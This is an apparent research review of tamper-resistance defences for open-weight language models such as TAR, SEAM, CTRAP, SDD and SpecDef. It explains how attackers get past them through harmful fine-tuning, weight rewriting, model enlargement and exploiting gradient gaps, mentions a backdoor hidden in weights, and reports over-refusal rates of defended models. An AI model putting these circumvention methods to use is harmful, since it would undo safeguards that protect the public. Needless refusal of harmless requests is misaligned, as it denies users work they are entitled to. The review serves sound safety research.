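Qi and colleagues write that these defences "may still increase the costs to adversaries in some cases", and that later versions could be more durable. They also think a safeguard that only stops ordinary users from weakening a model by accident could be useful, as long as its designers don't claim it does more.

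### Many models and a searching attacker

TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, tests models in the same way. Its main comparison covers 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, mostly from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of them are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended and released, including TAR.

The nine attacks fall into four classes:

- Five involve harmful fine-tuning or a variant that also makes the model easier to jailbreak.
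- One uses harmful fine-tuning in French, to see whether damage in one language affects others.
- Two use only harmless data, to imitate accidents.
- One manipulates the model's internal representation of the prompt while leaving the weights alone.

For each fine-tuning attack on each model, a program tried 40 configurations and looked for the most harmful result in which the model lost at most 10% of its general ability, the benchmark's condition for usefulness. The harmfulness score came from StrongREJECT and reflects whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. General ability was measured with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

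At least one attack succeeded against each model, with a harmfulness score above 74%. The highest scores for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights were between 86% and 90%. Hossain and colleagues found about the same vulnerability in a smaller test of two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights.

Most of the released defences made little difference. CRL, which groups a model's representations of harmful prompts together so that it can't give detailed answers to them, had a highest score of 87%, compared with 88% for the undefended model. (Two of TamperBench's authors had helped to design CRL, so this part of the test was not independent, but the result didn't flatter their method.)

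TAR did better, but an attacked TAR model was also much less capable than an attacked undefended model. Its highest harmfulness score was 12 percentage points below the undefended model's. Its average over the malicious attacks was 41% according to a second grading program, against 76% for the undefended model. But the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the undefended model scored about 45%. The usefulness condition compares each model with its own score before the attack, so an attacked TAR model could pass with about 16%.

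### Seven defences built from scratch

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The seven were Booster, CRL, CTRL, RSN-Tune, SDD, T-Vaccine and TAR. SDD was the only collapse design they included; they left out SEAM, CTRAP, TokenBuncher and Self-Destruct.

None of the seven defences withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within four percentage points of the undefended level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 85% to 79% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models tested.

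Flaws in the copies could explain such results, so the researchers checked most of the copies against the original papers. Their TAR model, for example, averaged 71.7% against five of the original attackers, compared with 76.0% without the defence. TamperBench tests refusals, where Tamirisa and colleagues had also found that TAR helped only slightly, so it is a harder test for TAR than one of weapons-related knowledge would be.

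Several of the defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a shorter attack in which almost all the data was harmless. They tuned two defences against it. The first, Booster, trains a model so that one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning improves its harmful answers as little as possible. It cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 56% to 7%, but Llama-3-8B's only from 56% to 41%. The second, a simplified version of TAR, cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 39% to 22%. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model still scored at least 82%.

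This agrees with what Qi and colleagues had suggested. A defence may protect a customer whose data contains a few bad examples but do almost nothing against someone who uses only harmful data and tries 40 configurations.

### How much delay the defences buy

A defence that eventually fails could still be useful if it slowed attacks enough. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* measures this delay for ten earlier defences, almost all of them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Rosati, who led this work, was also the first author of the RepNoise paper, so he was reporting the failure of a method he had helped invent. But the paper also proposes a new defence, which gave him a reason to stress the weaknesses of older ones.

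The researchers fine-tuned each model to recover knowledge of biological weapons, at five settings from gentle to strong. They counted the steps until the model answered more than 60% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The table gives averages over three runs for four of the models.

| Defence | Accuracy before attack | Gentlest setting | Second | Third | Fourth | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
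| None | 48.2% | 93 steps | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM, an unlearning method | 20.4% | 120 steps | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 steps | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

TAR worked at the gentlest of the five settings, where its accuracy had hardly changed after 510 steps, while the undefended model passed 60% after 93. At the other four settings, the TAR model's accuracy rose from 29% to above 60% within about 130 steps. Those four results matter more because the attacker chooses the setting.

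TAR did slow the attack, which took three to seven times as many steps as on the undefended model at the four stronger settings. The undefended model's higher starting score could explain some of that difference, but the ELM model started lower than TAR and still recovered in 20 to 33 steps. TAR took roughly two and a half to four times as many steps as ELM. RepNoise took about as long as ELM at three of these settings and somewhat longer at the strongest.

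The delay these defences cause is small in practice, since even an attack with thousands of training steps can take little compute. According to Hossain and colleagues, Casper and colleagues had noticed that defences generally do worse in outside tests than in their designers' own. Papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best result in outside tests is several hundred.

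The comparison also included a model from Deep Ignorance, a project that filtered dangerous material out of the training text from the start. This model began at 40.8% and reached only 47.6% after 510 steps at the fourth setting, but it passed 60% after 126 steps at the strongest setting. The result at the fourth setting gives some support to the view that keeping knowledge out of a model works better than hiding it afterwards.

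### Thinner evidence on the collapse designs

None of the ten defences in that comparison was designed to make a model collapse, and Qi and colleagues didn't test a collapse design either. The results are still a reason for caution about designs such as SEAM and CTRAP, which also rely on predicting what an attacker's training will do. But TAR's failure doesn't show that SEAM fails, because an attack that gets past TAR's resistance might still make a SEAM model collapse.

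SDD has had the most systematic outside test, as part of TamperBench. Hossain and colleagues first tried to repeat the original experiment. They found little protection at the training speed given in SDD's paper, so they increased that speed 40-fold. Their results then partly matched the originals. The model resisted fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, and its general ability fell after fine-tuning on 50 or 100.

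So the damage that Chen and colleagues described can occur. But when the search program was limited to harmful models that kept at least 90% of their general ability, it found attack configurations that worked almost as well against SDD as against no defence. These attacks used 1,350 examples, far more than the 100 in Chen and colleagues' largest comparable test. A collapse defence can withstand such a search only if every configuration that makes the model harmful also ruins its general ability, and damage in a few typical runs doesn't establish that.

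TamperBench also shows why tests of collapse need an undefended model for comparison, which SDD's original test of general ability lacked. When the program maximised harmfulness without requiring the model to stay useful, one attack reduced the undefended Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Heavy harmful fine-tuning can do great damage by itself, so a fall in general ability after an attack isn't enough to show that a defence caused it.

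The main outside evidence on CTRAP comes from Feng and colleagues, who were proposing TokenBuncher as an alternative. On average across their models and reinforcement-learning algorithms, CTRAP lowered the harmfulness score by 10.1 percentage points, RepNoise by 2.7 and TokenBuncher by 52.4. CTRAP therefore leaves a serious gap against reinforcement-learning attacks, but Yi and colleagues designed it for attackers who supply example answers to a fine-tuning service. Nobody outside Yi's team seems to have published a test of CTRAP against that attack.

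SEAM did badly in two outside tests of harmful training, but both tests are weaker evidence because the testers made their own versions of SEAM. In the test by Kuo and colleagues, harmful fine-tuning succeeded almost as often against SEAM as against an undefended model. To compare SEAM fairly with TAR, they trained their SEAM models on the dialogue data that TAR's designers used for refusals. They also trained them for 2,000 steps, while Wang and colleagues had used 500. Feng and colleagues' version had lost much of its mathematical ability before any attack.

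Either SEAM is weaker than its designers' results suggest, or it is hard to reproduce. Difficulty reproducing it would also be a problem for developers, who would have to build the defence into a new model rather than download Wang and colleagues' version. A test like the one Qi and colleagues ran on TAR could show which explanation is right. It would start from a SEAM model that the designers accept as correctly made, confirm that the model collapses under the original attacks, and then search for attacks that make it harmful without collapse. No such test seems to have appeared.

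The SEAM, CTRAP and SDD teams also don't seem to have published replies to these outside results. Qi and colleagues ran most of their TAR tests on its second release, as Tamirisa and colleagues had asked, so their main findings apply to the improved version.

### When no training takes place

In 2026, Kuo and colleagues got harmful answers from SEAM-protected models without fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar result for a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard.

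The traps in SEAM and CTRAP act only through harmful training steps, so they do nothing if nobody trains the model.

A stronger trap wouldn't solve this problem. The released model has to work normally for honest users, so it keeps its general abilities and may also retain much of the harmful knowledge from its original training. Until someone starts harmful fine-tuning, the main obstacle to using that knowledge is the model's tendency to refuse. SEAM's unlearning term makes harmful answers less likely, but the 2026 results show that users can still obtain them.

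An attacker also has no reason to start with a method that triggers a collapse if an easier one gets useful answers from the model as released. Self-Destruct avoids this gap because it reacts to harmful prompts, but a user who has the weights and knows about the mechanism can remove it.

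## Can weights alone stop a determined attacker in principle?

The defences that failed in independent tests may have had flaws that a better design could avoid, but a mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of designs. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* proves, under its assumptions, that an attacker who knows about a defence that slows training can restore fast training by making the model larger. There seems to be no such proof for designs that make a model collapse. However, the gradient trap has a geometric gap, and an attacker can keep a spare copy of the weights.

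### Why one steep direction slows everything

Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. High curvature limits how far training can safely move the weights in one step.

Suppose a loss has curvature L in one steep direction and curvature 1 in one gentle direction. Each step of size η multiplies the distance from the lowest point in each direction by 1 − η × curvature. If L is 10, a step size of 0.1 reaches the lowest point in the steep direction in one step and halves the distance in the gentle direction in about 7 steps. If L is 1,000, the same step size multiplies the distance in the steep direction by −99, and training diverges. The step size has to fall to about 0.001, and halving the distance in the gentle direction then takes 693 steps.

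The general formula for gradient descent on a smooth loss is

$$k \ge \frac{\left(L\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|\right)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

- k is the number of training steps.
- L is the smoothness constant, an upper limit on the curvature. If the weights move a certain distance, the gradient changes by at most L times that distance.
- θ₀ stands for the released weights and θ\* for weights where training could settle, because the gradient there is zero. The bars give the distance between them.
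- ε is the target. Training counts as finished once the length of the gradient has fallen to ε.

With a distance of 1, a target of 0.5 and L = 10, the formula gives (10 × 1)² / 0.5² = 400 steps. With L = 100 it gives 40,000, so ten times the curvature means a hundred times as many steps. The effect is weaker in easier conditions, such as a simple bowl-shaped loss. There, the number of steps needed by the best method that uses only gradients grows with the square root of L, so ten times the curvature means about three times as many steps.

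The formula gives an upper bound on the number of steps training needs, so a large L doesn't by itself prove that an attack will be slow. The limit on step size is the more convincing argument.

A defender could also try to increase the distance in the formula. The researchers consider this unpromising, because a pretrained model is already close to weights that suit most new tasks, and earlier attempts to move it further away were ineffective. SEAM's unlearning term looks like one such attempt. Another idea is to release the model with weights where training gets stuck. Such weights are rare and hard to find, and a little randomness is enough for training to escape them, so curvature is the remaining option.

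### Raising curvature without changing the answers

The paper's method, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), uses the fact that different weights can produce the same outputs. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a and then by b. If both are 1, the output equals the input. If a is 1,000 and b is 0.001, the output is the same, but adding 0.001 to b doubles the output. For an input of 1 and the squared-error loss ½(ab − t)², where t is the right answer, the curvature with respect to b is a², which has risen from 1 to 1,000,000.

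In a real network, each weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. SpecDef greatly increases the largest stretches in some layers and adds layers that cancel the increase. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the curvature of the loss rises with the stretch. Modifying ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-weight model, takes under 15 seconds. On Llama-3.1-8B, SpecDef changed general benchmark scores by at most about one percentage point, even when it multiplied the stretches by a billion.

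An attacker then has trouble finding a usable step size, because large steps break the model and steps small enough to avoid this have no effect. The table compares models with and without SpecDef at strengths that worked.

| Model and attack | Without SpecDef | With SpecDef |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, relearning biological-weapons knowledge after unlearning | Over 60% accuracy after 20 to 120 steps | Every run broke the model by step 10; accuracy 17% to 20% |
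| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful fine-tuning | Over 60% harmfulness after 40 to 293 steps | Every run broke the model by step 10; harmfulness 2% to 4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, harmful fine-tuning | Over 60% harmfulness after 193 to 580 steps | Every run broke the model by step 10; harmfulness 0% to 26% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, relearning nudity | Nudity in 119 of 205 images on average | Nudity in none |

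Although the theory behind SpecDef is about slowing training, in practice it usually stops an attack by breaking the model, much as self-destruction would. The researchers count a language model as broken when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, has doubled. Three training methods designed to cope with high curvature also failed to get past SpecDef at high strengths. At lower strengths it is unreliable, and a small increase in curvature can even speed up an attack.

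SpecDef impedes all further training, whether harmful or not. An earlier workshop abstract by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, describes it as a global lock that makes training too slow and unstable to succeed on any later task. A law firm could run the model but couldn't train it on contracts. The abstract compares the lock to digital rights management, the technology meant to stop people copying films and music. That technology has legal backing because people can break it.

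### What it costs to undo

The proof that attackers can undo this kind of defence has two parts. The first shows that only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. The second shows that an attacker can bring their stretches back down, without changing the model's outputs, by making the model larger. The argument rests on these assumptions:

- The model's inputs have a limited size. This holds for language models, where each token enters as a fixed list of numbers.
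- The other parts of the network cannot amplify signals without limit. The proof covers a simple layered network, and the researchers extend it to common modern designs under mild technical conditions.
- The defence works by raising curvature.
- The attacker knows this and can afford to train a larger model.

The scaling favours the attacker, because the size of the enlarged model grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the defender increases the stretch. Each time the defender multiplies the stretch by ten, the attacker only has to add roughly the same amount to the model as the time before.

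The researchers measured this on SmolLM2-360M, a small chatbot that loses its safeguards within 10 steps of ordinary harmful fine-tuning. They applied SpecDef to all its layers at three strengths, each ten times the one before. Restoring fast training required making the model about 4, 6 and 10 times as large, respectively. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, still well within a home computer's capacity.

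The researchers had only enough computing power to test the attack on Llama-3.1-8B with one defended layer, where it succeeded. If the tenfold figure held for a fully defended version, the attacker would have to train a model of 80 billion weights or more. That would deter many hobbyists but still cost far less than training a comparable model from scratch. The researchers conclude that methods like theirs are useful for safety, where the aim is to prevent accidents, but offer little security against well-resourced attackers such as states.

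### The same model can learn at different speeds

If a defender can rewrite a model so that it gives the same answers but learns more slowly, an attacker may be able to rewrite it so that it learns faster. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that any guarantee of slow relearning must therefore hold for the fastest-learning equivalent version the attacker can reach.

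They tested this on two models from Deep Ignorance, one trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. They trained each version for 293 steps on questions about biological weapons. Rewriting a model took no extra data or training and did not change its initial answers. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Version | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
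|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, rewriting removed the filtered model's resistance. On new questions, it shrank the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from about 15 points to 6, and with only three runs it is hard to tell whether the remaining gap is real. This weakens the case that filtering gives more durable protection than unlearning. The filtered model's slow recovery in earlier tests may have come partly from the particular way its weights stored the function, which could have been stored in other ways.

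Older defences are vulnerable to similar treatment. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, a model defended with RepNoise reached only 46% accuracy after 510 training steps, but a slightly rewritten version of it reached 63% after 26 steps.

Even perfect removal of knowledge from a model doesn't guarantee that relearning it will be slow. Rosati and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs a × x, where x is 1 or −1 and the right answer is always x. With a = 0, the model always outputs 0, which contains no information about the answer. Its loss is ½(a − 1)², so a single training step of size 1 sets a to 1 and makes every answer correct. They say that filtering and unlearning can still be useful, but that a guarantee would need to limit how the model changes during an attack.

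### Whether the limit covers collapse designs

No source settles whether the proof applies to designs such as SEAM and CTRAP. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* applies its conclusion to any method that maximises training time for unsafe goals. The researchers did not test SEAM or CTRAP, partly because no defended models were publicly available. They examined RepNoise, TAR and several unlearning methods, and found ordinary stretches in the weight matrices. Those defences therefore don't work by raising curvature the way SpecDef does, and the paper states that its framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class".

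Collapse designs probably fall mostly outside the proof, judging by how they work. The proof concerns how quickly an attacker can lower the harmful loss, while SEAM and CTRAP let that loss fall and try to damage the model's other abilities in the process. Faster training doesn't help an attacker if it also brings the damage forward. SEAM may be a partial exception, because its unlearning term is meant to cause delay. Also, if some of SEAM's collapse under strong attacks comes from steps that are too large for the curvature, an attacker might avoid that part of the collapse by reducing the curvature.

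A design outside the proof could still fail, but someone would have to show it in another way.

### The gap between opposed gradients

SEAM's trap depends on the angle between the harmful and benign gradients. Unless they point in exactly opposite directions, part of the harmful gradient lies at right angles to the benign one. Moving the weights against that part lowers the harmful loss and, to first order, leaves the benign loss unchanged. "To first order" means that the calculation ignores curvature. If c is the cosine similarity between the gradients, the share of the harmful gradient's squared length that remains available is

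$$1 - c^2$$

| Cosine similarity | Share still available |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 75% |
| −0.8 | 36% |
| −0.95 | about 10% |
| −0.99 | about 2% |
| −1 | 0% |

The earlier two-weight example had a harmful gradient of (1, 0), a benign gradient of (−0.8, 0.6) and a cosine similarity of −0.8. An ordinary attack step lowered the harmful loss by 0.1 and raised the benign loss by 0.08. Suppose the weights change by (−0.036, −0.048) instead:

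$$\Delta L_{\text{harm}} \approx 1 \times (-0.036) + 0 \times (-0.048) = -0.036$$

$$\Delta L_{\text{benign}} \approx (-0.8) \times (-0.036) + 0.6 \times (-0.048) = 0$$

The attacker makes 36% as much progress and does no first-order damage. Wang and colleagues' plots show only that the angle is more than 90 degrees, so its cosine could be anywhere below zero.

The angle between the two gradients also seems to depend on how the model stores its weights. Suppose an equivalent version of the two-weight model stores the first weight at four times its size and divides it by four wherever it is used. The first entry of each gradient is then a quarter as large, so the gradients become (0.25, 0) and (−0.2, 0.6). Their cosine similarity changes from −0.8 to about −0.32, and the share available rises from 36% to 90%. This is an inference from Rosati and colleagues' argument, and they did not test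 it. A real network allows only some rewritings of this kind, and nobody seems to have tried them on SEAM.

Curvature can still make the gap hard for an attacker to use. The step above has a length of 0.06. If the benign loss has a curvature of 100 in that direction, the step raises it by about ½ × 100 × 0.06² = 0.18, five times the drop in the harmful loss. A step a tenth as long lowers the harmful loss by 0.0036 and raises the benign loss by 0.0018. That ratio is much better for the attacker, but such short steps make the attack far slower. The safe direction also changes as the weights move.

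A model's general ability includes writing, arithmetic and following instructions, each with its own gradient, so a step that leaves the average loss unchanged can still damage one of them. In Wang and colleagues' own test, an attacker who added harmless data to protect the model's abilities did not raise harmfulness above 10%. Wherever the gradients for harmfulness and general ability are not exactly opposed, an attacker can take a small step that makes the model more harmful without raising its average loss on general tasks. This doesn't prove that repeating such steps will produce a harmful model that is still useful.

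### Training past the defence

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument that does include collapse designs. They examined fifteen defences and found that each is designed for a limited kind of attack. For example, CTRAP simulates a single harmful step, and SEAM relies on a link between gradients that it creates before release. The defender acts once, and nothing maintains the protection while the attacker keeps changing the weights.

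To test this, they applied six defences, including CTRAP and SDD, to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three intensities. This was an outside test of CTRAP against the kind of training data it was designed to defend against. The model became more harmful in all 72 runs, by an average of 37 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest intensity, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 51.5% and 52.7%, compared with 52.8% for the undefended model.

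Some attacks damaged the model. At the highest attack intensity, CTRAP's harmfulness score on Zephyr-7B rose from 2.8% to 52.1%, while its average on general benchmarks fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, a real loss but far from collapse. Attacks did more damage to Qwen3-8B under VAA, a defence that isn't designed to cause collapse. General ability fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, and harmfulness ended at 24.1%. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness below 7% throughout, though the model was less capable from the start.

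Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once and did not test SEAM. Their results show that CTRAP's one-step simulation didn't protect against long attacks, but not whether SEAM's more direct link between gradients would last longer.

### Why self-destruction is different for a file

An attacker who keeps the original download of a model loses only one training run when a copy collapses, and can try again. By contrast, some payment terminals erase their encryption keys when someone opens the case, and a thief gets only one attempt per device because the terminal holds the only copy of the keys.

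If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the average cost of getting one success is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

At $20 a run and a 5% chance of success, an attacker would spend $400 on average to succeed. To raise that to $1 million, the defence would have to hold the chance of success to 1 in 50,000. Real attackers could spend less, because each failure helps them choose the next attempt. They can also save the model at intervals and go back to a version from before the collapse. Zloczower and colleagues saved 21 versions in each run to follow how harmfulness and ability changed.

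If a trap caused collapse along every route within the attacker's budget, p would be zero and spare copies wouldn't help. Retained copies therefore don't rule out a collapse defence, but it has to meet a much higher standard than a physical device does. A released model has to survive every attempt that anyone makes for as long as somebody keeps the file, while a terminal has to survive only the attempts a thief can make before it erases its keys.

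*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* suggests defences outside the weights: hardware that checks what software it is running, and encryption that controls what people can do with a model. These might limit the number of attempts an attacker can make, but only if people could no longer freely copy and alter the weights, and that freedom is what makes a model open-weight.

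## What do these defences cost legitimate users?

Most people who download and alter open-weight models mean no harm, but a defence built into the weights affects them too. The protected model may be less capable than the original, learn new tasks less well or refuse harmless requests. Honest users might also accidentally trigger the capability collapse meant for attackers.

### Ability before any fine-tuning

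SEAM, which causes harmful training to damage a model's other abilities, reduced Llama-2-7b's performance very little. Wang and colleagues found larger losses on some newer models, as these zero-shot scores show.

| Model | Original | With SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3b | 60.1% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 65.9% | 63.3% |
| Llama3-3b | 54.8% | 51.0% |
| Llama3-8b | 61.5% | 55.2% |

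Llama3-8b lost about 17% of its ability above the level of guessing, while Llama-2-7b lost 3%. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but most of the evidence that SEAM preserves usefulness comes from Llama-2-7b, the oldest of the five.

An outside measurement supports the larger figure. Kuo and colleagues trained their own SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B, and its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 68.0% to 63.0%. Their TAR version scored 47.4%.

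Some defences did far more damage. When Hossain and colleagues applied CTRL and T-Vaccine to Llama models, MMLU-Pro scores fell from 38–46% to 7–9%. Most questions in that test have ten options, so these models did no better than guessing. Attackers could still raise the models' average harmfulness to 70% or more, so users would have lost a working model in return for very little protection.

Poorly chosen settings cause some of this damage. Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for two defences on three models, and the loss of ability shrank in five of the six cases. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the loss with Booster fell from 14 percentage points to 8.

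### TAR's side effects

Qi and colleagues tested the second release of TAR's biosecurity model on a wider range of tasks than its designers had, and found much worse damage.

| Test | Original | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 20.4% | 4.2% |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
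| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |

The model often produced nonsense in these tests. This can go unnoticed in a multiple-choice test, where a model only has to favour the right letter, but a mathematics problem requires several coherent sentences. Hossain and colleagues found that about 8 of the 27 points TAR lost on MMLU-Pro came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

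The damage also affected answers to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 questions such as "What is microbiology?" and used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the answers' perplexity, or how unpredictable they were as English text. Higher perplexity means less fluent text. The original model's answers scored 3.8, and those of the second TAR release scored 16.4. The first release's answers scored 5.0, but that release had also kept more of the weapons-related knowledge.

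TAR also raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered, from 22.2% to 32.2% on one test and from 4.3% to 18.8% on another. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR's training may have made the model forget some of its original refusal training.

### Fine-tuning for legitimate tasks

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b with and without SEAM on several harmless tasks. The two versions learned them about equally well.

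| Task | Original | With SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying film reviews | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Sorting news by topic | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| School mathematics | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| Following general instructions | 40.4% | 43.7% |
| Exam questions in mathematics and logic | 44.7% | 43.3% |
| Exam questions in medicine | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Exam questions in law and politics | 52.8% | 53.5% |

CTRAP, which aims to make a model repeat a single word after harmful training, also did well on average. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 500 examples per task. Average accuracy was 93.7% with CTRAP and 93.0% without it on film reviews, 84.9% and 85.6% on news, and 40.7% in both cases on school mathematics.

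Results varied around these averages. On Qwen2-7B, CTRAP lowered the mathematics score from 60.5% to 57.5%, the lowest score among the six methods compared. On Gemma2-9B, it raised the score from 50.7% to 53.8%. Each test used 1,000 problems, so chance could produce a gap of three points in either direction.

There is less evidence on TAR. Its designers fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics texts. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions, but only from 28.1% to 30.1% on questions about biological weapons. A customer can teach a TAR model something new, at least in a subject far from the blocked one, but SpecDef and Self-Destruct rule out fine-tuning of any kind.

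### Wrongful refusals

A model can also fail its users by refusing harmless requests. Wang and colleagues tested this with XSTest, which contains both unsafe prompts and safe prompts that sound dangerous. The original model refused 24% of the safe prompts, and the SEAM model refused 16%. Both models refused all the unsafe prompts.

They then fine-tuned both models on 2,000 sensitive but harmless prompts with helpful answers. Wrongful refusals fell to 14% for the original model and 8% for the SEAM model. The SEAM model still refused 98% of unsafe prompts, compared with 90% for the original. The SEAM model's zero-shot score rose slightly, to 52.4%.

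Kuo and colleagues found the opposite effect when they measured how often three sizes of Llama model refused ordinary, harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

| Model size | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.5% | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| 3 billion weights | 0.4% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| 8 billion weights | 0.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% |

The two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues started from an older model that already refused many safe prompts, while Kuo and colleagues used newer models that almost never refused ordinary ones. Kuo and colleagues also trained SEAM for longer and on different data. Their largest SEAM model refused about one harmless request in 40, which users would notice.

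When the models did answer, SEAM models scored at most 0.8 points below undefended models on a 100-point measure of how closely their wording matched reference answers. TAR models scored 2.7 to 6.1 points below. This suggests that SEAM doesn't garble ordinary writing as TAR does.

Closing gaps in a defence can make a model wrongly refuse more requests. Kuo and colleagues proposed extra training to resist abliteration, the removal of refusals without fine-tuning. Adding this training to SEAM on a small Gemma model raised wrongful refusals from 3% to 9%, but adding it to TAR lowered them from 13.5% to 5%.

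### The developer's computing bill

CTRAP's training took 8.18 hours, about 2.9 times as long as the 2.85 hours for ordinary safety training. Peak memory use rose from 35.75 to 42.47 gigabytes. Both increases come from calculating three gradients at every step.

SEAM's training time was 135.7, compared with 43.7 without the self-destructive loss. Wang and colleagues give no unit, so the figures are useful only for comparison. Six earlier defences took between 63.8 and 161.9 on the same scale, so SEAM is towards the high end of their range.

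The developer does this extra computation once per model, and customers do none when they fine-tune. It is also tiny compared with the computation needed to train a large model from scratch. But the developer needs more than a single run's worth, because it has to find settings that work. Wang and colleagues searched for a new learning rate for each of the four other models they protected. Twenty trial runs of CTRAP at 8.18 hours each would take almost a week, not counting the time to test the results. Wang and colleagues had too little computing power to try SEAM on very large models, so how much computation it needs there is unknown.

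### Who might set off the trap by accident?

A legitimate user could set off a gradient trap if their data pushes the model in roughly the same direction as harmful data would.

A simplified calculation shows how much resemblance might be too much. Let c be the cosine similarity between the harmful and benign gradients, which SEAM makes negative, and let r be the similarity between an honest user's gradient and the harmful one. The best case for the user is that the rest of their gradient agrees with the benign one as far as possible. Even then, a small training step raises the loss on ordinary text if

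$$r > \sqrt{1-c^2}$$

| Similarity of harmful and benign gradients (c) | Resemblance to harmful data at which damage begins (r) |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.60 |
| −0.95 | 0.31 |
| −0.99 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 0 |

Bringing the gradients closer to exact opposition leaves attackers less room, but it leaves honest users less room too.

By this calculation, the harmless-looking examples that Yi and colleagues tested, which had a similarity of 0.40 to harmful data, would be safe to train on at c = −0.8 but not at −0.95. This comparison is only illustrative because they didn't measure similarity on a SEAM model. The formula also ignores curvature, and a small rise in loss wouldn't mean that the model had collapsed.

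Fine-tuning on ordinary data can make an undefended model more harmful, as Alpaca did. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports the same effect in three models fine-tuned on Dolly, another ordinary instruction dataset. In *All-in-One* (2026), fine-tuning on Wikipedia text triggered a malicious behaviour hidden in a model's weights, while fine-tuning on programming instructions hardly did.

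The people most at risk are those whose work involves harmful material.

| User | Why the data may resemble an attacker's | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderation team | It contains abuse, threats and other harmful text | Up to 20% harmful data mixed into harmless data |
| Medical developer | It may discuss poisons, overdoses or self-harm | SEAM on medical exam questions |
| Computer security company | It may explain how attacks work | No direct test |
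| Safety researcher building a deliberately harmful test model | It contains harmful answers, exactly as an attacker's does | The harmful fine-tuning tests themselves |

The effect on moderators may depend on what they train the model to write. A model that learns to label messages as abusive produces only the label, while one that learns to write realistic abuse as test material does what an attacker's model does. The tests on mixed data don't show what would happen in either case, because they combined harmful answers with ordinary data. SEAM's general ability hardly changed in those tests. CTRAP's trap was partly active on mixed data, with its collapse loss falling more slowly than on purely harmful data.

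The medical test is reassuring but narrow, since choosing the right option in an exam is different from explaining what dose of a drug is dangerous. SEAM's law and politics test included security studies, but that subject covers international relations rather than computer security.

Results from a defence that has no collapse mechanism give security companies some reason to worry. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that this defence, a method of protecting AI agents, wrongly flagged 45% to 65% of harmless security-related samples, compared with 3.3% to 6.7% of general ones. The result shows that a model can learn to treat a whole subject as suspicious.

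SEAM's test with sensitive but harmless prompts is the closest to a direct test of false triggering, and the model didn't collapse. But Wang and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights in that test, and in their attack experiments this kind of training didn't cause collapse even with harmful data. A fairer test would train the whole model on the sensitive prompts, at an intensity that causes collapse when the prompts are harmful.

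A safety researcher who wants a harmful test model will be affected, because making one requires the same kind of fine-tuning that the trap is designed to stop. They would need an unprotected copy from the developer or a different model.

### Compression, merging and long training

Users also alter models in ways that involve no sensitive data. Many quantise the weights, storing each with fewer digits so that the model runs on a smaller computer. Others merge models by averaging their weights, or continue training on millions of harmless documents.

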